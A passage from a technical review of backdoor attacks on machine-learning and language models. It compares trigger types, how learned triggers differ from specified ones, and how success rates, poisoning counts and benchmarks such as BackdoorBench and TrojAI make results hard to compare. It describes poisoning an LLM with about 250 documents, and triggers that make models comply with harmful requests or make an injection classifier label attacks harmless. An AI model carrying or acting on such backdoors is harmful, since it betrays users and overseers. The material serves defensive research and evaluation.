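*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* also reports a backdoor that the five features did not control. The model learned to associate dates in 2027 with Israeli content, and then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions with a 2027 date. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. The paper interprets the five shared features as a switch into a different mode of behaviour, whereas this backdoor is a narrow association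 with one subject.

### Payloads, outputs and the trigger's own effect

Iwahana and colleagues concluded that backdoors with different payloads may have little in common, while the sparse-autoencoder researchers found common features. Both could be right, because cosine similarity compares the whole change in a layer, while the sparse-autoencoder method selects a few features because they recur. Two backdoors could share five features and still differ in most other respects. For a single payload, however, the overlap might only reflect similar answers, since two triggers that lead to the same harmful reply will presumably have similar activations just before the model writes it.

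Iwahana and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways, using the two inserted strings on Llama. They first looked for prompts on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and found only four among the 99. In one, the model gave a description under one trigger and code under the other. The internal changes were still similar in the middle and later layers. But both answers complied with the request, so the similarity could come from compliance itself.

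The second test addresses that possibility using an optimised suffix that makes a model comply without relying on a planted trigger. The researchers found 16 prompts for which the suffix and both triggers produced nearly the same answer. The changes the two triggers caused inside the model were more similar to each other than to those the suffix caused, so compliance alone does not explain the similarity. Neither test included a style or sentence-structure trigger, so it is unclear how much of the 0.6 to 0.8 similarity across types comes from the answers.

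Some triggers may also affect a model that was never trained to respond to them. Before planting a Biblical-style dummy, Iwahana and colleagues measured how nine models responded to harmful requests in that style. Each model had a backdoor, but none had trained on Biblical style as a trigger. The "ASR" was still between 72% and 86%, compared with at most 23% for the same requests in ordinary wording. The figures were similar across the three kinds of backdoor, which suggests that the rewriting itself weakens refusals or confuses the keyword check used to count them.

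Biblical style may be what Huang and colleagues call a positive trigger for this payload. If so, part of its trigger-activated change would also appear in a model with no backdoor. Running the rewritten requests through such models would show how large that part is.

### Specified and learned triggers

Trigger categories usually describe the specified trigger, which is what the attacker put into the poisoned samples. The learned trigger is whatever the trained model responds to. The two can differ because training only rewards the model for getting its examples right. If every poisoned sample contains the same five-word phrase, the model can get those samples right by responding to the whole phrase or to any part of it that doesn't occur elsewhere in the training data.

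Let S be the set of inputs that the attacker's trigger function produces, and L the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) estimates the share of S inside L, and the false-trigger rate estimates the share of ordinary inputs inside L. Neither rate measures how far L extends beyond S, because testers rarely try inputs that are neither ordinary nor in S.

Lelle (2026) tried such inputs in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that people download to adapt a language model to a task. Lelle's adapters made the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B classify prompts as harmless or as injection attacks. The specified trigger was a reference to an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and the payload was the label for a harmless prompt. With 25 poisoned samples added to 546 clean ones, the ASR was 100%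 and clean accuracy about 96%.

Lelle then tested the backdoor with 42 other openings. References to RFC documents activated it 96% of the time on average, whatever the RFC number. References to other standards, such as ISO, activated it only 17% of the time, even when they had the same structure. The model had mostly learned the token "RFC" rather than the complete citation the attacker had specified.

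The learned trigger also depended on the model. When Lelle used the same specified trigger on Llama 3.2 1B, the adapter responded to openings that began with a lower-case "per", including a random phrase. The average ASR was 90% for these openings and 5% for others. When Lelle returned to Qwen with a longer trigger made of common words, the backdoor tolerated some changes of wording but needed several of the words together, and it didn't respond to the other kinds of opening.

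All these specified triggers belong in one category, a fixed string inserted at the start of the text, but the learned triggers were a rare token, a common word and a combination of words. The learned trigger matters for detection because Lelle's behavioural test tries a set of openings and checks for unusual responses. The test separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when the set included wording close to the learned trigger. Without such wording, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, but one of its two measures failed entirely on the longer trigger.

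Iwahana and colleagues' figures show a similar effect. Before they planted "BadMagic" as a dummy trigger, they tested it on models whose only backdoor responded to a different, random string. It raised the compliance rate from 5% to 33% on Llama, from 14% to 34% on Qwen and from 4% to 12% on Mistral. On models with a style or sentence-structure backdoor, it raised the rate by at most seven percentage points. The category did help here, since a backdoor for one strange string responded partly to another.

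Image backdoors can also respond to more than their specified triggers, as with Turner and colleagues' faint corner pattern and the alternative patterns in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. A tester who tries only the specified trigger can therefore conclude that a backdoor has been removed when it is still there.

The learned trigger can also be narrower in some respects. Wu and colleagues' model did not respond to the square when it appeared in either bottom corner, but a scheme that records only "visible, local patch" would not distinguish between corners.

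Categories based on the specified trigger therefore describe the poisoned data accurately, but they predict less reliably which inputs will activate the trained model's backdoor or which defences will work on its internals. Papers could also report the attack success rate for partial, altered and related triggers, on both the backdoored model and a clean one. For Lelle's Llama adapter, this would change the trigger's description from "a citation of RFC 8472" to "almost any prompt that begins with 'per'", which an ordinary user might easily type by accident.

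## Why success rates from different papers cannot be compared as printed

Two papers can run the same attack on the same dataset at the same poisoning rate and still report very different results. With 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.3% for WaNet. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics*, a 2023 study by Abad and colleagues, reported at most 59% at that rate. Both figures may well be right, because the experiments differed. Tajalli and colleagues' attacker controlled the training of a ResNet18, while the attacker in the 2023 study could only poison data, and the victim retrained only a small part of a larger network. The argument for a shared categorisation depends on researchers matching such conditions, or at least reporting them.

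### Settings in 19 attack papers

Abad and colleagues listed the settings of 19 earlier attack papers. The poisoning rates range from 0.5% to 50%. The patches range from a single pixel to 25% of the image, and they sit in the bottom-right corner, the centre, any corner or a random place. Some are white, some yellow and some a random colour.

The study describes all 19 entries as patch attacks, but only six give a patch size. The other 13 include WaNet's warp and ReFool's reflections. The lowest poisoning rate stated for the six entries with a patch size is 5%.

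The figures are also less exact than they look. The list does not distinguish between a patch that spans 25% of an image's width and height, which is about 6% of its area, and one that covers 25% of the area. It also gives WaNet a poisoning rate of 20%, although the same study describes the attack as poisoning only 10% of the images.

### Patch size, position and colour in 11,120 models

To find out how much these settings matter, Abad and colleagues varied them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They used square patches 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image, in five positions and three colours, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2% and four network architectures. They also ran WaNet and SSBA, and they trained every configuration five times. They report 11,120 backdoored models. (That total seems to include green patches on MNIST, which they say they didn't use because the digits are greyscale.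 Without those, the configurations add up to 9,920.)

| Change | Setting | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch width from 6% to 8% | ResNet on CIFAR-10, black, bottom right, 1% poisoned | 40% | over 90% |
| Larger patch | GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, black, top right | about 10% | over 80% |
| Patch width from 6% to 8% | AlexNet on MNIST, white, bottom left | about 10% | up to 80% |
| Black to white | GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, 4% wide, in a corner, 0.5% poisoned | about 10% | almost 90% |
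| Poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% | SSBA, best result | 50% | 90% |
| Poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% | WaNet, best result | 12% | 59% |

The change in the first row is small. The researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels across, so the patch grew from about eight pixels wide to about ten. Every scheme described so far would put both patches in the same category.

The best position for a trigger depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches narrower than 8% of the image worked about equally well in any corner and worse in the middle. On Tiny ImageNet, they worked reliably only in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects are usually centred in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images but often are not in Tiny ImageNet. The effect of colour also depended on the dataset. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image did little because the corner is already black.

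They conclude that the size of a patch matters more than the poisoning rate, but that may hold only within the ranges they tested, which were fourfold for both area and rate. Their highest rate, 2%, is below every rate listed for the six earlier papers that give a patch size, so their results can't be used to correct those papers' figures. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested patches from 1 to 96 pixels wide on models that learn by imitating recorded actions, and found no benefit from making them larger than about 5 × 5 pixels.

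The 2023 study also doesn't test clean-label patches, because all its patch attacks change the labels. None of its four architectures is a transformer. The victim uses a common practice called transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on other photographs and retraining mostly the last layer. Abad and colleagues think backdoors are easier to plant when training starts from scratch. AlexNet hardly learned the backdoor this way, so they retrained more of its layers than in the other three networks, which lowered its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from about 46% to 22%. Comparisons between AlexNet and the others therefore reflect differences in both architecture and the amount of retraining.

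### The score of a model with no backdoor

Some of the variation in published success rates comes from the test and not from the attack. Some tests include triggered images that already belong to the target class, like the stamped birds in the CIFAR-10 example, and others leave them out. Suppose the test set has K equally common classes and the model still recognises a share h of the triggered images from the target class. The two ways of counting are then related by

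ASR (all inputs) = h/K + (1 − 1/K) × ASR (target class left out).

When all inputs count, including those already in the target class, a model with no backdoor has a success rate of about 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This holds even for a fairly inaccurate model if its mistakes are spread evenly, because the images it wrongly puts in the target class roughly make up for those it wrongly leaves out. Tajalli and colleagues' clean model, for example, classified only about 59% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly.

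| Classes | Example | Clean model, all inputs | A true ASR of 60%, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive or negative reviews | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 60.4% |
| 200 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 60.2% |

The last column assumes that h is 1. The distortion is largest for weak attacks and datasets with few classes, and is close to zero for an attack that works 99% of the time.

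*BITE* (2022) and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* both exclude the target class when measuring ASR. If a paper doesn't specify whether it does, readers can often infer this from the ASR of its failed attacks. In the 2023 study, Abad and colleagues measured ASR on a fully triggered test set. Many failed attacks scored about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but about 0% on Tiny ImageNet, as we would expect if target-class images were included. WaNet and SSBA also had an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 after the fine-pruning defence. A reader could conclude that one triggered image in ten still fooled the model, when the backdoor may have been completely removed.

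Tajalli and colleagues almost certainly left images of the target class out of their success rates. Their weakest attacks on Imagenette, which has ten classes, scored 0.565% and 1.02%, but if target-class images had been counted, even a failed attack would have scored about 10%. On a ten-class dataset, a score of 10% therefore means total failure in a study that counts those images and a weak but real effect in one that leaves them out.

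Even when target-class inputs are left out, a clean model can score above zero if the trigger itself confuses it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, gave triggered text to models that had never trained on poisoned data. On SST-2, a two-class collection of film reviews, style triggers, which rewrite the text, had an "ASR" of 79% to 85% on these clean models. An inserted word scored only 8.92% on the same dataset, so target-class inputs are an unlikely cause. Shen and colleagues give two other reasons: some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the training data, and some rewriting changes the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one.

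One proposal is to subtract the clean model's score from the backdoored model's. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, this reverses the ranking of two triggers for the language model BERT.

| Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style | 82.27% | 95.64% | 13.37 points |
| Sentence structure | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 points |

On a hate-speech dataset, one style trigger scored 90.75% without poisoning and 90.93% with it, so the poisoning added almost nothing.

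Subtracting the clean model's rate puts style triggers at a slight disadvantage. When a clean model already gives the attacker's label 82% of the time, poisoning can add at most 18 points. The difference can instead be divided by the share of inputs on which the clean model did not give the attacker's label. By that measure, the style backdoor achieved 75% of the possible increase and the sentence-structure backdoor 94%. Sentence structure still comes out ahead, but by much less than in a comparison of the raw gains, which were 13 and 88 points.

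### Why clean-label attacks need lower rates

The clean-label poisoning rate is capped, for example at 1% on CIFAR-100 for a single target class. The practical limit is lower, because a model that never sees an unaltered image of the class has trouble recognising one. Tajalli and colleagues stayed below the cap on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Highest clean-label rate used | Poisoned images | Share of the target class |
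|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 350 | 70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.4% | 400 | 80% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the dirty-label attack BadNets had an attack success rate of 99.97% at a 5% poisoning rate (5,000 images), and the clean-label attack Narcissus had 98.82% with 400 images. When both used 300 images (0.3%), BadNets fell to 94.04% and Narcissus was more successful at 98.97%. On CIFAR-100, matching the rate widened BadNets' lead, from 100% against 70.9% to 99.8% against 33.1%. Readers can't apply a standard correction for the lower rate, because the effect depends on the dataset.

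Text papers have the same problem. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* poisons 0.3% of the data in its dirty-label tests and 3% in its clean-label tests, so its clean-label attack success rates come from ten times as much poisoned data as its dirty-label rates.

### Poisoning rate or number of samples

Any two attacks can swap ranks when the poisoning rate changes, whatever their labelling. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.8% for BppAttack and 98.5% for WaNet at a rate of 5%, but 69.5% for BppAttack and 95.3% for WaNet at 2%. The gap at 5% is small enough to be chance, but the gap at 2% is harder to dismiss, even though WaNet's results vary between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, BppAttack's ASR dropped from 98% to 5% when the rate fell from 5% to 0.3%. In a test on a model that writes hardware code, *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that average ASR rose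 from 45.51% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 97.01% at 10%.

Papers that report the same poisoning rate may poison different numbers of samples, because their datasets differ in size. They may also calculate the rate from different totals. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, the 5% poisoning rate is a share of the training frames labelled with the action "gas", not of all frames.

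*Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a paper on speech models, reports the number of poisoned samples instead of the poisoning rate, on the grounds that the rate is unsuitable for comparison. Both measures rank attacks on a single dataset in the same order. The choice matters when datasets differ in size, and these differences are largest for language models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack was meant to make the models output gibberish. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work with 100.

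Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Someone who compared only these percentages would conclude that the largest model was about 22 times as easy to attack, even though both models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned samples again largely determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

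Later tests support part of this. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, though none of their 161 fine-tuning runs succeeded with fewer than 750. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models further on clean data, and the final ASR was 0.0% for all three. This could be due to their payload, a particular command that may be harder to learn than gibberish, or to the further training, since Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training.

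Attack success rate (ASR) also varied across model sizes when more documents were poisoned. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same trigger, Hu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.6% on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the middle one may be due to chance. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the base model. Lelle repeated the "RFC" attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen and found that it needed fewer poisoned examples than on the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

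*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) kept the poisoned examples fixed and changed only the number of clean ones. The payload was answering in German when the user was called Michael. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did so, but when 100,000 clean examples were added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time. The attack success rate rose even though the number of poisoned examples stayed the same and their share of the training data fell, so neither quantity alone determines it.

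The explanation is easier to see in their version with digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but no unpatched images of 0 to 4, so the model could fit the labels by learning that those five shapes mean "7", without using the patch. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified only 9.8% of them as "7". They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The model could no longer fit the labels by shape alone, so it had to use the patch, and the share classified as "7" rose to 60.5%.

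This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results. For every harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer, their training data included a harmful request without the trigger and with a refusal, so it already had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. A near-constant count of poisoned examples may therefore depend on the clean data including enough examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. Most dirty-label image attacks meet this condition because the training set still has thousands of images of trucks and cats without the trigger. For other attacks, a paper would need to report the poisoning rate, the number of poisoned examples and the kind of clean data before readers could compare its ASR with another paper's.

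### What counts as success for a language model

An image classifier either outputs the attacker's label or it doesn't. A language model's reply needs interpretation, and the interpretation depends on the payload. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* uses four definitions of ASR in one set of experiments:

- for harmful answers, the verdict of LlamaGuard3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe;
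- for unwanted refusals, whether the model explicitly refuses;
- for sentiment, whether it gives the wrong label the attacker chose;
- for the password and bias backdoors, whether the reply follows a set format.

For gibberish output, Souly and colleagues counted a success when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. For a second payload they counted replies that switched from English to German, and for a third they had GPT-4o judge whether the model complied with a harmful request. Iwahana and colleagues also studied harmful requests, but they counted a success when the reply contained no words typical of a refusal.

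Two judges can give different scores to identical replies. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests with the trigger. It gives 70 harmful answers, 12 off-topic replies and 18 refusals, five of which use wording that isn't on the keyword list. Keyword matching counts every reply as a success except the 13 refusals that match the list, so the ASR is 87%. A perfect classifier of harmful content would give 70%. A defence that damaged the model so that it rambled might raise the keyword score.

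The score of a clean model also depends on the payload. In Hu and colleagues' tests, clean models never produced the attacker's command, so the baseline is zero. For harmful requests, the baseline depends on how often the model would have complied anyway, which can be most of the time, as the Biblical-style test showed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities that the two rates estimate must be worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to judging one medical treatment by three-year survival and another by two-year survival. A larger sample would not help, because the two figures measure different things. They wrote about jailbreaking, which uses prompts to get past a model's safety training, and left out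 attacks that involve fine-tuning. But neither condition depends on how the attacker gained influence over the model.

Papers differ in how they count repeated attempts. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt. For their most successful 4-billion-parameter configuration, the attack success rate was 92.7% if a prompt counted as a success when any of its 32 replies contained the payload, and 50.9% if every reply counted separately. They prefer the first figure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a sensible way to measure the danger of an agent in long use, but most other papers test each input once.

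A reader can't convert one figure into the other. For a different trigger, the same researchers report 1.8% per reply. If all replies had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed for

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

of prompts. The measured figure was 10.5%, because the successes were concentrated on a few prompts.

### An invented example

Paper A and Paper B are invented, as are their numbers. Both describe attacks on a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker wants the model to label negative reviews as positive. The test set has 1,000 reviews of each kind.

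Paper A uses an inserted word as its trigger. It poisons 5% of the training set and adds the word to all 2,000 test reviews. The model labels 1,900 of them positive, so the paper reports an ASR of 95%. Paper B uses a formal writing style as its trigger. It poisons 1% of the training set and rewrites only the 1,000 negative test reviews in that style. The model labels 800 of them positive, so the paper reports an ASR of 80%.

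Paper A's 1,900 successes include 1,000 reviews that were already positive (assuming the model gets all of those right). Without them, the ASR is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Suppose someone repeats Paper A's attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the model labels 1,650 of the 2,000 reviews positive. The ASR is 82.5% by Paper A's method of counting, but 650 out of 1,000, or 65%, by Paper B's.

| What is the same in both papers | Paper A | Paper B |
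|---|---|---|
| Neither rate nor test set (as printed) | 95% | 80% |
| Test set only | 90% | 80% |
| Poisoning rate only | 82.5% | 80% |
| Both | 65% | 80% |

Paper A stays ahead after either correction alone and falls 15 points behind after both.

The order still depends on how we correct for the clean model's mistakes, because Paper B's trigger rewrites the whole review. Suppose a clean model labels 40% of the rewritten negative reviews positive, compared with 5% of the negative reviews containing Paper A's trigger word. Shen and colleagues' subtraction gives 60 points for Paper A and 40 for Paper B, which puts Paper A ahead again. Dividing each result by the share of reviews that the clean model had not already labelled positive gives 63% for Paper A and 67% for Paper B, which puts Paper B ahead.

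## What benchmarks hold fixed when they compare attacks

Anyone comparing attacks from two papers has to correct for differences in the test set, the poisoning rate and the clean model's mistakes. A benchmark removes much of that work by rerunning both attacks with the same data, training code and scoring. How much it removes depends on which settings its designers fix.

Wu and colleagues describe TrojanZoo (2022) as the closest predecessor of their BackdoorBench. TrojanZoo had 8 attacks and 14 defences, and its developers used it to study how a trigger's size and transparency affect an attack. OpenBackdoor, also from 2022, is a framework for comparing attacks on text models.

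### BackdoorBench's grid of experiments

BackdoorBench contains code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues evaluated 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences at five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%). They used four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the GTSRB traffic signs) and four model architectures (three convolutional networks and a transformer).

A full grid would have 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 combinations of attack, defence and setting. Wu and colleagues report 11,492, about three-quarters. Some of the missing combinations are impossible. Three of the defences need a model with batch-normalisation layers, which a standard vision transformer doesn't have, and a clean-label attack with one target class can't reach a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. If all the available results are averaged, the average for a clean-label attack could therefore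 be taken over lower poisoning rates than the average for BadNets.

Every attack in the grid uses the same images and the same training recipe, with no extra techniques to improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues also publish the poisoned datasets and trained models, so someone with a new defence can test it on the same models used to test earlier defences.

The trigger's own settings still differ from attack to attack. BadNets has a patch size, Blended an opacity and WaNet a grid that controls how finely the image bends, and there is no common scale for them. When Wu and colleagues varied settings on CIFAR-10, they found that most attacks and many defences were sensitive to one or two of their own. NAD, for example, has a setting for how closely the repaired model must imitate a teacher model. Clean accuracy fell sharply when it was too high, and Blended's backdoor survived when it was too low.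 A ranking in BackdoorBench therefore compares attacks and defences at particular settings.

Wu and colleagues excluded attacks from their benchmark if they had too many settings or if their results varied too much between runs, because such attacks are hard to reproduce. This is sensible for a shared codebase, but it means the benchmark provides little evidence about attacks that work only with careful tuning.

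### The defence effectiveness rate

To score a defence, BackdoorBench combines the fall in ASR with any loss of clean accuracy. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) comes from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*:

DER = [ max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) + 1 ] / 2.

If a defence lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% (invented numbers), its DER is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5, and one that leaves the ASR unchanged but lowers clean accuracy by 20 points scores 0.4.

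At a 5% poisoning rate on the ResNet model, most defences had a high DER against BadNets, but most had a low DER against Blended on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that Blended is still a strong test for a defence, although both attacks date from 2017 and many later attacks have much more elaborate triggers. The comparison is more informative than one between separate papers because the benchmark tested both triggers against the same defences, on the same architecture and at the same poisoning rate.

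However, a backdoor that is easy to remove can still have a low DER if its ASR was low before the defence. If an attack starts with an ASR of 40%, a defence that removes it completely without reducing accuracy scores only 0.70. A defence that reduces another attack's ASR from 95% to 40%, also without reducing accuracy, scores 0.775, although the trigger still works 40% of the time. Anyone comparing DERs therefore also needs the ASR before the defence.

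BackdoorBench also records robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class. After a defence is applied, the model might classify a truck with the square as a ship instead of a bird, the target class. Measured by ASR alone, the defence would be a complete success, even though the image is still misclassified. The share of triggered images assigned to neither the target class nor the correct one rose with the number of classes, from its lowest on CIFAR-10 to its highest on Tiny ImageNet.

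### Why one poisoning rate is not enough

A benchmark that fixes the poisoning rate makes two attacks easier to compare, but the result may hold only at that rate. ABL is a defence that sets aside the training images a model learns unusually fast, then trains the model to forget them. Wu and colleagues ran it against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. None of the 500 images that ABL set aside was poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when it was 10%.

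Fine-tuning on clean images also worked better against this attack at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5%. Wu and colleagues found that the backdoored model classified 99% of those images correctly at the 5% rate and 92% at the 10% rate. They suggest that a model with more errors to correct changes more during fine-tuning, which disrupts the backdoor.

The clean-label design may explain those errors. On CIFAR-10, a 10% rate puts the trigger on every image of the target class. A model that had trouble with one class in ten would score roughly 92%. If the design is the cause, the result depends more on the labelling strategy than on the trigger, and it might not carry over to a dirty-label attack at the same rate.

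### TrojAI's changing rounds

The US intelligence research agency IARPA organised its comparison differently in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. Its evaluators built clean and backdoored models, and research teams competed to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. They released the models in rounds, each with its own task and kinds of trigger. Teams received some models to practise on and submitted detection software, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen.

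| Type of model | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Coloured polygons on a traffic sign or in the background, and colour filters over the whole image |
| Object detectors | Polygons, later with textures |
| Text and language models | Inserted words and short phrases |
| Agents in simulated worlds | Altered observations, patterns of lava squares or wall colours, and bystanders moving in formation |
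| Security software | Patterns of features in PDF and Android files, and bytes in network traffic or programs |

Some polygons worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and a single model could have up to four triggers. The payloads varied too. A triggered object detector might overlook a zebra, and a triggered language model might answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product.

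The evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other rounds to see how well they worked on unfamiliar models. Several of one team's December detectors also did well on the August models, but none of its December detectors did well on the February models. The same team's February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Another team's February detectors did well only on their own round. These results show that the detectors were specialised, but the rounds differed in many ways besides the trigger, so we can't tell what the detectors were specialised for.

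An analysis of the September 2022 round isolates trigger type better. It covered 96 detectors that had passed a quality threshold, from six teams. Their accuracy on backdoored models dropped by more than 20% when the model had no colour-filter trigger. This is surprising, because many detection tools search for a compact patch and a colour filter doesn't use one. But the analysts had selected detectors that did well in this round, and the teams may have tuned them to its filters.

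Even a programme of this size tests few of the possible combinations. In the February 2021 round, the settings the evaluators could control allowed about 900 million different models, and the analysis covered about 300.

Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique developed for one kind of AI often fails on another and needs considerable work to adapt. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger from the model, as UNICORN does, was arguably the most successful approach. They also found that detectors were very sensitive to the trigger's characteristics, and that no method could be guaranteed to remove a backdoor completely.

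### How the choice of models affects TrojAI's results

TrojAI's evaluators also made choices that favoured some detectors. They trained models from scratch where they could, because a backdoor added by fine-tuning is easier to find by comparing the model's weights with those of the clean original. Training large language models from scratch cost too much, so the evaluators fine-tuned existing ones.

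They also admitted a model to a round only if its backdoor worked well, which in the April 2024 language-model round meant an ASR above 95% for every trigger. The top four detectors separated that round's official clean and backdoored models perfectly. When the evaluators tried them on models with less successful backdoors, performance varied widely and was roughly as good as guessing in the worst case. A perfect score in the 2024 round may therefore show only that a detector finds strong backdoors. However, the test with weaker backdoors used only 12 models, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors made much less difference.

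For backdoor removal, TrojAI used a score called fidelity:

Fidelity = [ (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before ] × [ accuracy after / accuracy before ].

Because fidelity divides by the original ASR, completely removing a weak backdoor can still earn a full score. In the earlier example, the defence that cut ASR from 40% to zero had a DER of 0.70 but has a fidelity of 1. The one that cut ASR from 95% to 40% had a DER of 0.775 but has a fidelity of only 0.58. The two scores rank the defences in opposite orders, so comparing results from BackdoorBench and TrojAI requires a common score as well as common settings.

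### Benchmarks for language and vision-language models

BackdoorLLM is a benchmark of attacks and defences for large language models. Iwahana and colleagues built their experiments on its code, so their study shows what a shared framework can hold constant when comparing attacks on text. In their main experiments, they varied only the trigger, giving each attack 200 poisoned examples, 20,000 clean examples and the same training settings.

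Their dummy trigger, "BadMagic", also appears in *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text as input. Sharing code makes results easier to compare, but it can mean that the evidence for a whole category comes from one or two trigger strings.

The earlier *BackdoorMBTI* (2024) combined three types of data and eleven datasets in one toolkit for testing defences. *BackdoorVLM* focuses on attacks. It found that earlier work on vision-language models used "highly heterogeneous, and often incomparable, threat models". It tested 12 attacks with text triggers, image triggers or both on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The five payloads are refusing to answer, adding an unwanted sentence, complying with harmful requests, swapping one concept for another and describing the wrong picture.

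In the main comparison, the attacker could only add data, and the poisoning rate was about 1%. The results for the refusal payload were:

| Trigger | ASR on LLaVA | ASR on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Small noise patch (BadNets) | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Faint cartoon overlay (Blended) | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Inserted word and noise patch together | 100.0% | 100.0% |

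Like Lelle's adapters, the LLaVA model in the last row had learned only part of its specified trigger, even though the row seems to show a successful two-part trigger. The word alone set off the backdoor 100% of the time, and the patch alone never did.

The researchers then added training examples that paired only one half of the trigger with a normal reply. This helped little for the word-and-patch attack on LLaVA, where the word alone still worked 79.1% of the time, compared with 81.7% for both halves. For VL-Trojan, which uses an optimised patch and an optimised string, the string alone now worked only 9.3% of the time, while the full trigger worked 98.8% of the time. Two attacks in the same "text and image" category can therefore teach a model quite different rules, even in the same benchmark.

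The payload also matters, because a model may produce some payloads without the trigger. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, the noise patch had an ASR of 32.3% on LLaVA, but the same model complied with 26.1% of requests without the patch. The original LLaVA, before any fine-tuning, complied with 35.6%.

The benchmarks differ in what they keep the same for every attack:

| Benchmark | Triggers | Same for every attack | Different for each attack |
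|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | Patches, overlays, warps and other image triggers | Datasets, architectures, poisoning rates, basic training, scoring | Trigger strength and attacker access |
| TrojAI | Polygons, filters, phrases, and patterns in simulated worlds and files | The task and the scoring of detectors within a round | Triggers and training settings, which the evaluators varied on purpose |
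| BackdoorLLM, as Iwahana and colleagues used it | Strings, styles and sentence structures | Payload, number of poisoned examples, training, success check | The particular string, style or structure |
| BackdoorVLM | Words, sentences, image triggers and combinations | Clean training data, approximate poisoning rate, success check for each payload | Trigger strength and any optimisation of the trigger |

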